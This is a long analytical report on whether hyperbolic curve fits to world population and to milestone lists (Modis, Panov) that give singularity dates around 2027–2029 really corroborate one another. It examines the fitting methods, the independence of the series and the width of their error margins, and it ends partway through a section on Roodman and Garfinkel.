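# Whether curve fits that agree on a singularity date support one another

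## What a singularity date is and what agreement is said to show

Some mathematical curves become infinite at a definite date. Since 1960 a number of authors have fitted curves of this kind to very long historical series, such as the world's population or lists of turning points from the origin of life to the internet. The date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite is its singularity date, and for several of these series it falls between 2026 and 2029. Many of the authors work in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous story. Some of them make the convergence claim, which is that fits to different series support one another because they give nearly the same date.

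Turchin (2021) states the claim in a section heading of *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*: "All hyperbolic future growth projections converge around 2030". The Russian Big Historian Akop Nazaretyan had made a similarly strong claim in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), writing that researchers who extended the curve of accelerating evolution reached a "unanimous" result, with the curve turning vertical around the middle of the century. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, quotes the passage with the slightly softer wording "nearly unanimous".

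These two statements of the claim differ by about twenty years on the date, which is a problem for an argument from agreement. There is also less agreement among the researchers than the claim suggests. Nazaretyan names the economist Graeme Snooks, the physicist Alexander Panov and the inventor Raymond Kurzweil. Korotayev checked all three and found that Snooks never calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil took his curve for an exponential (which has none), and that Panov did calculate one and got 2004. Dobrolyubov (2019) nevertheless repeats the claim in *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, citing Nazaretyan. He writes that different estimates give a similar result, "the first half or middle of the 21st century", but that range is so wide that almost any set of dates would count as similar.

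### From the dates to a forecast about AI

In his version, Turchin collects four predictions and draws a forecast from them. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman AI came before 2005 or after 2030. Panov and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber each extrapolated from historical turning points.

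| Prediction | Date as first given | Updated date |
|---|---|---|
| von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | none |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 2030 |
| Panov | 2004 | 2024 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 2040 | 2036 |

The original dates run from 2004 to 2040. Turchin gives 2030 as the mean after updating, which is the average of 2030, 2024 and 2036. He then says that most hyperbolic predictions fall within 2030 ± 5 years, but 2024 and 2036 are each about six years from 2030. The remaining date, 2030, is the late end of Vinge's range, which was a personal judgement about AI rather than a fitted curve.

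The update to Panov's date shows how infinitely many events can fit into a finite time. In Panov's scheme, each interval between turning points is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Turchin takes 1991 and 2012 as the latest turning points, 21 years apart. The next interval is then 7.9 years, the one after it 2.9, and so on. The remaining intervals add up to 12.6 years, so the series ends in 2024.6. When he instead extends the scheme from Panov's own last points, 1830 and 1950, it ends in 2021.

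Turchin concludes from the table that a dangerous period of very fast change may begin in the 2020s, with wars and other catastrophes possible several years before the singularity date. He also uses the convergence as the fourth of five "partly independent" sources for his estimate of a 10 per cent chance of "Dangerous AI" before 2030. By this he means, roughly, AI that can cause a global catastrophe, whether by itself, by helping people build weapons or as part of a state. The other four sources are hardware growth, the progress of neural networks, expert polls and an argument from where today's observers probably stand in the history of AI research.

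So the convergence supports only part of a fairly modest forecast. Turchin acknowledges that the population law stopped working as early as the 1960s and that, apart from the pandemic, he saw no sign of history speeding up by the end of 2021. He never quite explains how to get from a curve of human numbers to a date for AI. He comes closest when he remarks that the combined number of people and computers would still be growing very quickly, which may be true, but nobody fitted the 1960 curve to computers.

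### Growth that ends at a date

In exponential growth a quantity grows in proportion to its own size. It doubles in some fixed period, then doubles again in the same period, and it is still finite on every date anyone cares to name. Hyperbolic growth is faster because the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity rises. In the simplest case the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the quantity:

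dN/dt = N²/C

Here N is the quantity, t is time and C is a constant. For population, the usual explanation for the square is a feedback in which more people make more inventions, which let the land support more people.

Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²) · dN/dt = 1/C. The left-hand side is the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N drops by the same amount, 1/C, every year. Its graph is a straight line sloping down, and a line like that has to reach zero on some date. Call the date t*. At an earlier time t the line still has t* − t years to fall, which means 1/N = (t* − t)/C. Turning that upside down gives the hyperbola:

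N = C/(t* − t)

As t approaches t*, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to nothing and N grows without limit.

Each doubling of N takes half the time remaining before t*. With 200 years left, N is C/200. It reaches twice that, C/100, with 100 years left, so the doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50 years and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the original 200 years.

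Korotayev models world population in millions as a hyperbola with C = 215,000 and t* = 2027. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same value and doubles every 100 years.

| Year | Hyperbola (millions) | Exponential (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1827 | 1,075 | 1,075 |
| 1927 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 1977 | 4,300 | 3,040 |
| 2002 | 8,600 | 3,620 |
| 2027 | infinite | 4,300 |

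The two curves stay fairly close for the first century and then diverge sharply. About eleven weeks before t*, the hyperbola passes a trillion people, which no one expects to happen, including the people who fit these curves. A singularity date is a parameter of a formula, like C. It helps describe the bend in the data up to the last observation, and an analyst can use it for that without believing that anything will be infinite in 2027.

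What becomes infinite also differs from one series to another. In the population series, it is the number of people. In a milestone list, which is a dated list of turning points in the history of life and humanity, it is the rate of turning points. Analysts calculate this rate as one divided by the number of years to the next turning point, and fit the same formula to it. If C is 2, the curve gives one turning point per century 200 years before t* and one per millennium 2,000 years before it. Korotayev points out in an appendix that the level of complexity behind such a rate rises only logarithmically as the time remaining shrinks, far more slowly than the population curve. So a population fit and a milestone fit can share a value of t* while describing different kinds of thing.

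Kurzweil calls his chart of accelerating milestones exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic. The difference matters for the convergence claim because an exponential has no singularity date, t*, to compare with those from other fits. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential is a straight line, while a hyperbola curves upwards. The hyperbola becomes straight only when the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the years left before t*. Kurzweil's milestones lie along a straight line on this second kind of chart.

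### How analysts choose t*

The analyst estimates t*, which can't be observed in the data, by trying different values and keeping the one whose curve passes closest to the points. The usual method is least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the points and the curve. Squaring stops gaps above the curve from cancelling gaps below it and makes one large gap count for more than several small ones.

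Suppose the observations are 1.0 in year 0, 2.1 in year 100 and 3.9 in year 150. For each trial date t*, the analyst chooses the value of C that fits best. The squared gaps then add up to about 0.018 for year 200, 0.005 for year 205 and 0.012 for year 210, so 205 is the least-squares choice among these three dates.

R² measures how much of the variation in the data the curve reproduces. An R² of 0 means that the curve does no better than a flat line drawn at the average, and 1 means that it passes through every point. In the invented example, the best date has an R² of 0.999, but the dates five years to either side have 0.996 and 0.997, which would also look superb on their own. The values are all high because a steeply rising series has so much variation that almost any steeply rising curve reproduces most of it. Korotayev reports values above 0.99 for the population series and for two milestone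 lists. These values show that the curves follow the data closely, but not how far t* could move before the fit became noticeably worse.

### Three conclusions that agreement might support

Authors can draw quite different conclusions from agreement between singularity dates, and they often shift from one conclusion to another. The labels below refer to these conclusions in the rest of the report.

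- (a) The past series follow one law.
- (b) The date is well determined.
- (c) Something will happen at that date.

Korotayev argues for (a). He seriously doubted the milestone lists at first, and began to take them seriously only after he had fitted two of them himself and got almost the same equation twice. He takes the match to show that rigorous regularities have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years. The exponent impressed him most, more than the dates did. In both fits the years remaining are raised to a power very close to 1, so a simple hyperbola is adequate. This emphasis is reasonable, since a shared law should show up in the shape of the curves. Matching dates would therefore give (a) little support if the shapes differed, and (a) could still hold without them.

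Hardly anyone argues for (b) separately, though it is the conclusion that agreement between dates would most naturally support. Two dates placed independently and at random within a century would fall within two years of each other only about 4 times in 100. The obvious explanation for such an unlikely agreement would be that both analysts had measured something real. Evidence is convergent when the possible errors in the results are unrelated, so that the results would probably not agree unless the conclusion were true. Two fits that share their data, or that tend to err in the same direction, can agree closely and still both be wrong. Turchin comes closest to stating (b) outright with his "± 5 years", but he gives no calculation for that margin. The margin he reports for Panov's original date is three times as wide.

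Nazaretyan and Turchin lean towards (c). Nazaretyan reasons that evolution on Earth cannot go on accelerating as it has for four billion years, and that a transition comparable to the emergence of life must therefore come within this century. In an essay published the following year, he expects one of three outcomes: a decline that ends in a lifeless planet, a long standstill as people retreat into virtual reality, or a passage from planetary to cosmic evolution. He is right that the acceleration cannot continue, since no real rate becomes infinite, but this implies only that the curve must fail at some point. It could level off without any dramatic transition, possibly decades before t*.

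Korotayev accepts much the same curve but rejects an explosion at the date. He reads the date as a sign that the long acceleration is giving way to a slowdown. In *The Singularity in Big History*, he and David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory similarly warn that a trend towards a singularity does not mean that the singularity will happen. The article summarises a book they edited.

Part of the trouble with (c) is that "singularity" has two meanings. Korotayev and LePoire trace its use for a historical event to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge later used the word in the same way. But a mathematician who fits N = C/(t* − t) uses it for a value of t at which the formula breaks down. Because both are called singularities, a table can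 list their dates in neighbouring rows and average them, as Turchin's does.

Some of the three conclusions can also hold while others fail. One law could govern all the series while the data left t* uncertain by decades, so (a) would hold and (b) would fail. The data could fix t* to within a year, but the date could still pass uneventfully because growth had already stopped following the curve. Something momentous could also happen in 2029 for reasons unrelated to any of the fits.

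The first step in testing the claim is to establish how Korotayev obtained 2027 and 2029, and how far either date can move before the fit becomes noticeably worse. The next is to ask whether milestone lists record history or only people's memory of it, and how many other dates an analyst could have reported. How strongly the agreement still supports the dates then depends on what the series have in common, and on whether they have stayed on their curves since the fits were made.

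## How the dates 2027 and 2029 were obtained

The oldest date, Friday, 13 November 2026, comes from the population series. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published that fit in *Science* and put the date in the title of their paper, *Doomsday*. Almost sixty years later, Korotayev fitted curves to two lists of milestones that other people had compiled, and got 2029 from one and 2027 from the other.

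### The population fit of 1960

Biologists who model a population in a limited space usually assume that growth per head falls as numbers rise, because crowding brings competition. This produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and a large coalition may protect its members from nature better than a small one. The authors therefore tried the opposite assumption, that growth per head rises with numbers:

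growth per head = a · N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants to be estimated from the data. If k is exactly 1, total growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the simple hyperbolic case. For other values of k the population follows a slightly more general curve:

N = K/(t* − t)^k

To estimate the three unknowns, K, k and t*, the authors searched the literature and found 24 figures for world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The figures came from encyclopaedias, almanacs, League of Nations and United Nations publications, and individual demographers. The authors removed figures they suspected of being copied from another source, since a single guess would otherwise have counted several times. They say in a note that they left 1958 out of the calculations, so the usual description of the fit as running from 1 CE to 1958 slightly overstates its range.

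Least squares gave t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = 179 billion ± 14 billion. The year 1900 is 126.87 years before t*, and 126.87 raised to the power 0.99 is about 120.9. Dividing 179 billion by 120.9 gives a population of 1.48 billion for 1900. The same calculation gives 2.43 billion for 1950. The typical (root mean square) deviation of the points from the curve was about 7 per cent.

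The authors chose Friday the 13th as a joke. The decimal .87 puts the date in mid-November, but two decimal places of a year can't separate the 12th from the 16th. The stated margin is far wider, at 5.5 years either way, or from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. Later writers usually call the 5.5 years a standard error, which would mean that the range covers the true value about two times in three if the model is right. The article doesn't specify the kind of margin, but it says elsewhere that the date can be predicted "within approximately 10 years", which is close to two standard errors and so fits the usual reading.

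Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the evidence of their own day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their paper doesn't show these calculations, but the trend makes sense, since a hyperbola bends most sharply near its end and the early part of the curve contains little information about where the end is.

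They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. The article's serious purpose was to argue for limiting family size, and its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The authors predicted that, without some control on births, their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

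When Korotayev compares this series with the milestone lists, he rounds t* to 2027 and the exponent to 1. He then fits the resulting hyperbola to more recent estimates of world population for the years 1000 to 1970 and gets an R² of 0.996. This shows that 2027 is compatible with the newer figures, but it isn't a second estimate of the date, because he took 2027 from the 1960 article. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko did refit the curve, using data up to 2023, and got 2030, with hyperbolic growth beginning only around 1700.

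### From Modis's milestones to 2029

Theodore Modis published his list of milestones in an academic journal in 2002 and in a magazine the following year. Kurzweil charted it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil's version has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated 5 years before the list's "present" of 2000. The entries in between are as varied as the first flowering plants, the first orangutan, the invention of agriculture and the fall of Rome. Many entries combine several events. The entry for 430 million years ago includes the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major animal groups) and the first trees, insects, reptiles and amphibians.

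Korotayev has many complaints about how both compilers chose, described and dated their milestones. He found another of Kurzweil's charts somewhat more convincing than this one, but he couldn't trace its data, whereas Modis had published all his dates. He also corrected a misprint in the magazine version, which put agriculture 19,200 years ago instead of 11,000, and he suspects that Modis dated a few entries from a "present" slightly earlier than 2000.

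Korotayev first converted the dates into rates. Kurzweil had charted the number of years from each milestone to the next, so Korotayev followed Panov and divided one by that number. The last milestone has no successor, so the 27 dates yield 26 rates.

For example, Modis groups the Industrial Revolution with the American and French revolutions and dates the group to 1775 (225 years before 2000). The next milestone, modern physics together with radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, falls in 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.0080 milestones per year.

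The second step is to find the curve. Korotayev used a power law with the same form as the population formula:

y = C/x^β

Here y is the rate, x is the number of years left before t*, and β is the exponent. In logarithms this is a straight line, log y = log C − β · log x, so an analyst can fit a line for each trial value of t* and keep the best. For Modis's list, the least-squares result was t* = 2029, with

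y = 2.054/x^1.003

and an R² of 0.9989, which Korotayev usually rounds to 0.999. Since 1.003 is so close to 1, he simplifies the curve to y = 2.054/x.

In 1775 there were 254 years left before 2029. The simplified curve gives a rate of 2.054/254, or 0.0081 milestones per year, which is one every 124 years. The actual gap was 125 years. Keeping the exponent at 1.003 raises the calculated gap only to 126 years. The next table uses this exponent to repeat the calculation for a selection of Modis's milestones.

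| Milestone | Years to the next milestone | Years on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | 2.0 billion | 2.1 billion |
| First mammals, 210 million years ago | 71 million | 108 million |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | 1.65 million | 1.12 million |
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | 6,093 | 5,520 |
| Fall of Rome, about 560 CE | 901 | 731 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 | 126 |
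| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 | 64 |
| DNA structure and the transistor, 1950 | 45 | 39 |

The Industrial Revolution is one of the best matches on the list. The gap after the first stone tools is almost 50 per cent longer than the curve implies, and the gap after the first mammals is about a third shorter. Across all 26 rates, the typical error is around 20 per cent.

The R² is still 0.9989 because it is calculated from the logarithms of the rates (recalculating it that way from Modis's dates gives the published figure). The gaps on the list range from 45 years to 6 billion years, so the rates vary by a factor of more than 100 million, and an error of 20 per cent is tiny by comparison.

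### Panov's revolutions and 2027

Panov presented his list at a seminar in Moscow in 2003 and published it in Russian in 2005. It contains 20 "biospheric revolutions", numbered 0 to 19. The first is the origin of life 4 billion years ago. Later ones include the oxygen crisis, when oxygen from bacteria poisoned much of the earlier life, as well as the rise of the reptiles, several stages in the making of stone tools, the first cities and the beginning of the Middle Ages. The last two are the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

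Korotayev treated this list in the same way as Modis's. Where Panov gives a range he took the midpoint, so that a revolution dated to between 25 and 20 million years ago went in at 22.5 million. The 1991 entry supplies the length of the last gap but has no rate of its own, which leaves 19 rates. The best fit was

y = 1.886/x^1.01

with t* = 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. The gap from 1950 to 1991 is 41 years, and the curve gives 43. For the gap before it, from the steam and electricity revolution of 1830–1840 to 1950, the figures are 115 and 107 years. Panov's own method had given 2004 for the same list, so 2027 depends on Korotayev's way of fitting the curve as well as on Panov's dates.

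The two equations look similar in all three parameters. The constants, 2.054 and 1.886, are easiest to understand through their reciprocals. If the rate is about 2/x, where x is the time left before t*, then the gap to the next milestone is about x/2. That gap is about half of the remaining time on Modis's list and slightly more than half on Panov's.

The value of 2 has no special significance, because it depends partly on Korotayev's convention of assigning each rate to the start of its gap. His colleague Alexey Fomin found that assigning each rate to the middle of the gap instead brings the constant for Panov's list closer to 1. The comparison between the lists is still fair, because both fits follow the same convention.

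### The case for independence

One compiler might have copied the other, or both might have copied the same textbook. Korotayev took care to rule out both possibilities.

He asked both men, and neither had known that someone elsewhere in Europe was compiling a similar list at almost the same time. Modis's article came out first, but Panov read it only in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him, more than a decade after Panov's own list was published.

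Korotayev then compared their bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis lists eleven sources, including books on human origins and astronomy, a museum timeline, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a private communication from a Nobel laureate in chemistry. All are in English, one of them translated from French. Panov lists thirty. Eighteen are by Russian scientists writing in Russian, nine are Russian translations of Western works, and only three are Western works in the original English. The compilers therefore drew largely on separate scientific traditions.

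When Panov prepared an English version of his article, he added nine references, four of them to the *Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Some of his dates also changed slightly. Korotayev therefore used the dates from the original Russian version.

The lists also differ a good deal. Modis's has 27 entries and Panov's 20, so at least seven of Modis's have no counterpart in Panov's. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both. They also share the date 1950, but Modis attaches it to DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Cold War, and Panov to the spread of information work. Both include the Cambrian explosion, but date it about 120 million years apart. Korotayev thinks the lists look most independent between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Even there, both include the extinction of the dinosaurs,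 the separation of the human line from other apes and the first stone tools.

An author who already believes in a hyperbola may choose events that fit it, perhaps without noticing. Korotayev's last argument is that neither Modis nor Panov had fitted this function to his list, so neither could have adjusted his milestones to improve the fit or to arrive at 2027 or 2029. Korotayev expected the equations to be fairly similar and writes that he was astonished at how close they were.

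This is a good argument about Modis but a weaker one about Panov, who had already described his list as a series of intervals that shrink by a constant factor. One of Korotayev's own appendices shows that such a series leads to the same hyperbolic equation. So although Panov had not used the function, he had been looking for a pattern that implies it.

These points make direct copying very unlikely. They also rule out the simplest kind of shared source, a single reference book from which both men took their dates. The two could still have absorbed the same general picture of the past from different books, and comparing their bibliographies would not reveal that.

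### Coincidence in the dates, and the exponent near 1

Korotayev is less consistent about the dates than about the law. In the main text he calls the closeness of the three values of t* "really impressive". In a footnote to that sentence, he points out that the population regression is more than fifty years older than the Panov one, and older than he is. He then says he would not take such similar values too seriously, because "there is a very high degree of coincidence here". The footnote also appears in an earlier version of the article, Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, so he did not add it later in response to criticism.

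People who cite him for the convergence claim rarely mention this caution. It matters because he calculated two of the three dates himself and does not treat their match as strong evidence.

He puts more weight on the exponents, which are 1.003 for Modis, 1.01 for Panov and 0.99 for population. An exponent of 1 would be natural if a single simple law governed all three series, but an exponent close to 1 is less surprising in a milestone list than it seems. The exponent is exactly 1 whenever each gap between milestones is the same share of the time left before t*. For Modis's list to have an exponent of 1.1, that share would have to change more than sixfold, for instance from 15 per cent at the recent end to 97 per cent at the ancient end, and very few people would compile a list like that. Because the lists cover so much time, any list whose milestones thin out fairly evenly into the past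 will have an exponent close to 1, whatever the reason for the thinning.

This doesn't apply to the population series, where nothing in how the data are prepared pushes the exponent towards 1. The 1960 estimate was 0.990 ± 0.009, so 1 is just outside the stated margin. A gap of that size is unremarkable if the margin is one standard error.

Korotayev also suggests why population and milestones might follow the same curve. According to Fomin's calculations, the number of people grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, once humans were driving change. The intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of revolutions would then be proportional to population, and both would become infinite on the same date. In that case the dates would agree because the two series are linked, so the series would not be independent measurements of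 the date.

The published figures for the three fits are as follows.

| Series | Data points | Exponent | t* | Stated margin for t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | up to 24 | 0.990 | 2026.87 | ± 5.5 years |
| Modis's milestones | 26 | 1.003 | 2029 | none |
| Panov's revolutions | 19 | 1.01 | 2027 | none |

Korotayev mentions error margins for these fits only once, when he says that the difference between 1.003 and 1 is "well within" them. He gives no figure for those margins, and he gives no margin at all for 2027 or 2029. The only published margin for any of the three dates is therefore the one from 1960, which is almost three times the two-year difference between the milestone fits.

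## How tightly each series fixes its date

The R² of about 0.999 for both milestone fits is very weak evidence that their values of t*, 2029 and 2027, are precise. Nearly all the variation that R² measures lies in the distant past, where moving t* by a few decades makes no visible difference to the curve.

Moving t* for Modis's list from 2029 to 2060 would add 31 years to the time between each milestone and t*, but that would be a large proportional increase only for the most recent milestones.

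| Milestone | Years left before 2029 | Years left before 2060 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | 11,029 | 11,060 | 0.3% |
| Fall of Rome, about 560 CE | 1,469 | 1,500 | 2% |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 254 | 285 | 12% |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 129 | 160 | 24% |
| DNA structure and the transistor, 1950 | 79 | 110 | 39% |

Only four of the 26 rates shift by more than 5 per cent: the three at the bottom of the table and the Renaissance. The other 22 help fix the exponent and the constant but contain almost no information about the date.

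### Modis's list with other dates

Modis published his dates, so anyone can repeat Korotayev's fit with a different t* and see how much worse it gets. The next table does this, using the best-fitting exponent and constant for each trial date. The row for 2029 is Korotayev's, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Trial t* | Exponent | R² | Gap after 1900 (actual: 50 years) | Gap after 1950 (actual: 45 years) |
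|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.996 | 0.9987 | 57 | 30 |
| 2029 | 1.003 | 0.9989 | 64 | 39 |
| 2060 | 1.011 | 0.9988 | 72 | 49 |
| 2080 | 1.015 | 0.9986 | 77 | 55 |

Moving the singularity date by 75 years changes R² only in the fourth decimal place. The curve for 2060 fits the 45 years after 1950 better than Korotayev's does, though it fits the 50 years after 1900 less well.

A standard way to get a margin of error from a table like this is to find the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, then move away from it in both directions until the sum has grown more than chance would plausibly explain. With 26 rates and three fitted quantities, the usual 95 per cent limit is a sum about 19 per cent above the smallest. For Modis's list, this gives a range from roughly 2003 to 2073. Holding the exponent at exactly 1 lowers the upper end to about 2058. The best date in this recalculation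 is 2031 rather than 2029, but R² is the same to four decimal places for both.

The range is approximate because the test assumes that errors in different gaps are unrelated. This isn't quite true, since moving one milestone lengthens the gap on one side and shortens the gap on the other. Still, a range of about 70 years is far wider than the two years between the dates from the two milestone lists, 2029 and 2027. Panov's list has fewer rates, 19 instead of 26, and there is no obvious reason it should fix its date more tightly. Two estimates this loose would typically differ by ten or twenty years even if the true date were the same for both lists, so some of the match has to be luck, and Korotayev's own footnote about coincidence is right on this point.

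The population series fixes its date more tightly than Modis's series does. The margin of error is roughly the typical error of the points multiplied by the time left before the predicted date at the recent end of the series. Modis's gaps miss the curve by about 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of the 79 years left in 1950 is 16 years. The population figures of 1960 miss their curve by about 7 per cent, and 7 per cent of the 77 years left in 1950 is a little over 5 years, close to the 5.5 that von Foerster and colleagues reported.

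The same rule of thumb fits their remarks about earlier rulers. The errors they give for Charlemagne, Elizabeth I, Napoleon and themselves are all between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then left.

### What a single event can do

Another check is to remove the most recent points and refit the curve. Leaving out the gap after 1950 moves the best-fitting date for Modis's list from about 2030 to about 2005. Leaving out the gap after 1900 as well moves it to the mid-2040s.

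Two gaps explain these jumps. The 45-year gap after 1950 is longer than the curve implies and pushes t* later, while the 50-year gap after 1900 is shorter than the curve implies and pulls t* earlier. With both in the list, the effects nearly cancel and the date is close to 2030. A slightly different choice of twentieth-century events would therefore have given a different date, even with the rest of the four-billion-year series unchanged.

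The effect is easiest to follow in a series with only three events. Let the first two intervals be d1 and d2, and suppose that every later interval shrinks by the same factor, d2/d1. The next interval is then d2²/d1, and all the remaining intervals add up to

time left after the last event = d2²/(d1 − d2)

Panov's last three events are the steam and electricity revolution (1835, the middle of his range), the information revolution (1950) and the collapse of the Communist bloc (1991). The intervals between them are 115 and 41 years. The formula gives 41²/74, or about 23 years after the last event, so the series ends in 2014. In the next table, only the date of the last event changes, while 1835 and 1950 stay fixed. Neither Panov nor Korotayev made these calculations.

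| Last event | Last interval (years) | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 39 | 2009 |
| 1991 | 41 | 2014 |
| 1995 | 45 | 2024 |
| 2000 | 50 | 2038 |

All four choices are defensible. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Panov's entry also mentions the globalisation of information, and Modis dates his internet milestone to 1995. A reader who thinks the internet mattered more than the end of Communism can therefore replace 1991 with 1995, which moves the singularity ten years later. Around 1991, each year of delay in the last event moves the end of the series by about 2.4 years, because the delay also makes the intervals shrink more slowly.

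A fit to the whole list is less sensitive than this, because the older intervals constrain the shrinking factor. But the dates are also uncertain. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, writes that each one can safely move by up to 30 per cent of its distance from the present, which is about 16 years either way for the information revolution. In the three-event series, moving that event from 1950 to 1934 gives an end date of 2068, and moving it to 1966 gives 1997.

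Panov adds that his analysis doesn't need accurate dates, and he is right for his purpose. He wanted to know how fast the intervals shrink over billions of years, so that he could extend the pattern backwards and estimate how long chemistry took to produce life (he got 5 to 7 billion years). An error of 16 years has no effect on that estimate, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether t* is 2014 or 2068.

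### The same list, fitted differently

Panov dated the singularity to 2004 ± 15 years. Korotayev got 2027 from essentially the same list, so the 23-year difference comes almost entirely from the method.

Panov numbered his revolutions in order, starting from 0, and assumed that the time left before t* shrinks by a constant factor from each to the next:

t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

Here t_n is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole period and α is the shrinking factor. On a logarithmic scale, the time left until the singularity date, t*, should then fall in a straight line as n rises. Panov found that the line was straightest with t* = 2004, which gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15.

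Panov's method treats each event's position in the list as data, so if Panov had overlooked a revolution among the early stone tools, every later event would have the wrong number. Korotayev's method uses only the length of each gap between events and the time left until the singularity when the gap began, so a missing event distorts only one gap. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show that 2027 is the correct date rather than 2004. If Panov's margin of 15 years is one standard error, the two dates are only about one and a half standard errors apart and don't conflict.

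Korotayev cites Panov's date of 2004 against Nazaretyan, but when he compares the two lists, he uses his own date of 2027 for Panov's list. This is reasonable, because a comparison should apply one method to both lists. But the two-year difference appears only with that method. With Panov's own date, the difference is 25 years.

The date also depends on how the analyst measures errors. Korotayev fitted the logarithms of the rates, so a 20 per cent error counts the same for the oldest rates as for the most recent. An analyst could instead fit the rates themselves, as people often do with population figures, but the ancient rates are so close to zero that only the last few gaps would then count. Fitting a simple hyperbola to Modis's list in this way gives a best date of about 2070, four decades later than the logarithmic fit, even though the formula and milestones are the same. Logarithms are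 the better choice for a list like this one because its dates are uncertain in proportion to their age.

### The growth exponent

The choice of function matters as much as the choice of method. In the growth law of 1960, the growth rate rises with some power of the population. The same law for any quantity N, with B (the growth exponent) as the power, is

g = a · N^B

Here g is the growth rate and a is a constant. Setting B to 0 gives an exponential, and setting it to 1 gives the simple hyperbola. Any B above 0 produces a singularity, but its date depends heavily on B.

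The formula for the date takes only a few steps. When N grows at the rate g, N^B grows at the rate B · g, and so does the growth rate itself. That gives dg/dt = B · g², which has the same form as the equation for the simple hyperbola. The reciprocal 1/g therefore falls by B every year. If it starts at 1/g0 in the year t0, it reaches zero after 1/(B · g0) years:

t* = t0 + 1/(B · g0)

Take something that was growing by 2 per cent a year in 1960.

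| Growth exponent B | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 |
| 0.55 | 2051 |
| 0.25 | 2160 |
| 0 | never |

World population was growing at close to that rate in the 1960s, and its growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968. With B = 1, the peak rate gives a date of 2016. The curve of 1960 has almost the same exponent (B is 1/k, or 1.01) but gives a date of 2027, because it was fitted to the size of the population over two thousand years and not to its growth in a single year. It implies growth of only about 1.7 per cent in 1968. Two reasonable readings of one series, with almost the same exponent, thus give dates eleven years apart.

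The value of 0.55 is David Roodman's estimate for the world economy, from his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The equation includes random shocks, so a plague or a war lowers output, which slows growth for some time afterwards, whereas an ordinary curve fit treats such an event only as a point that misses the curve.

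He ran the fitted equation forwards many times from 10,000 BCE. One of the first twenty runs became infinite before 3000 BCE, and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. Small chance differences early in a run moved the date by thousands of years. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063, which narrowly excludes both 2027 and 2029.

The 16 years probably understate the uncertainty. As Roodman says in a note, his calculations allow for random events and for uncertainty about the parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. With B at 0.55, a date of 2047 implies that output was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but it had doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula above gives a date of around 2068.

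Roodman tested the form of his equation at 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he refitted the equation to earlier data only, simulated many paths forward and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths, and at the next two dates, 1870 and 1913, it was higher than in over 90 per cent. At all four dates since 1990, it was low compared with the simulations. If the equation were right, high and low results would be mixed at random, but they come in runs, so the equation is missing something in the pattern of growth.

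In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman also notes that the infinity disappears if the model includes natural resources. Growth can then deplete the resources it depends on, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. Such a model can follow the same history without having a t*.

### One curve or several phases

Roodman's results led to an exchange with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who had tested whether economic history points towards a singularity. Garfinkel focused on the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output until the twentieth century, or B = 1. He concluded that the evidence did not support the claim.

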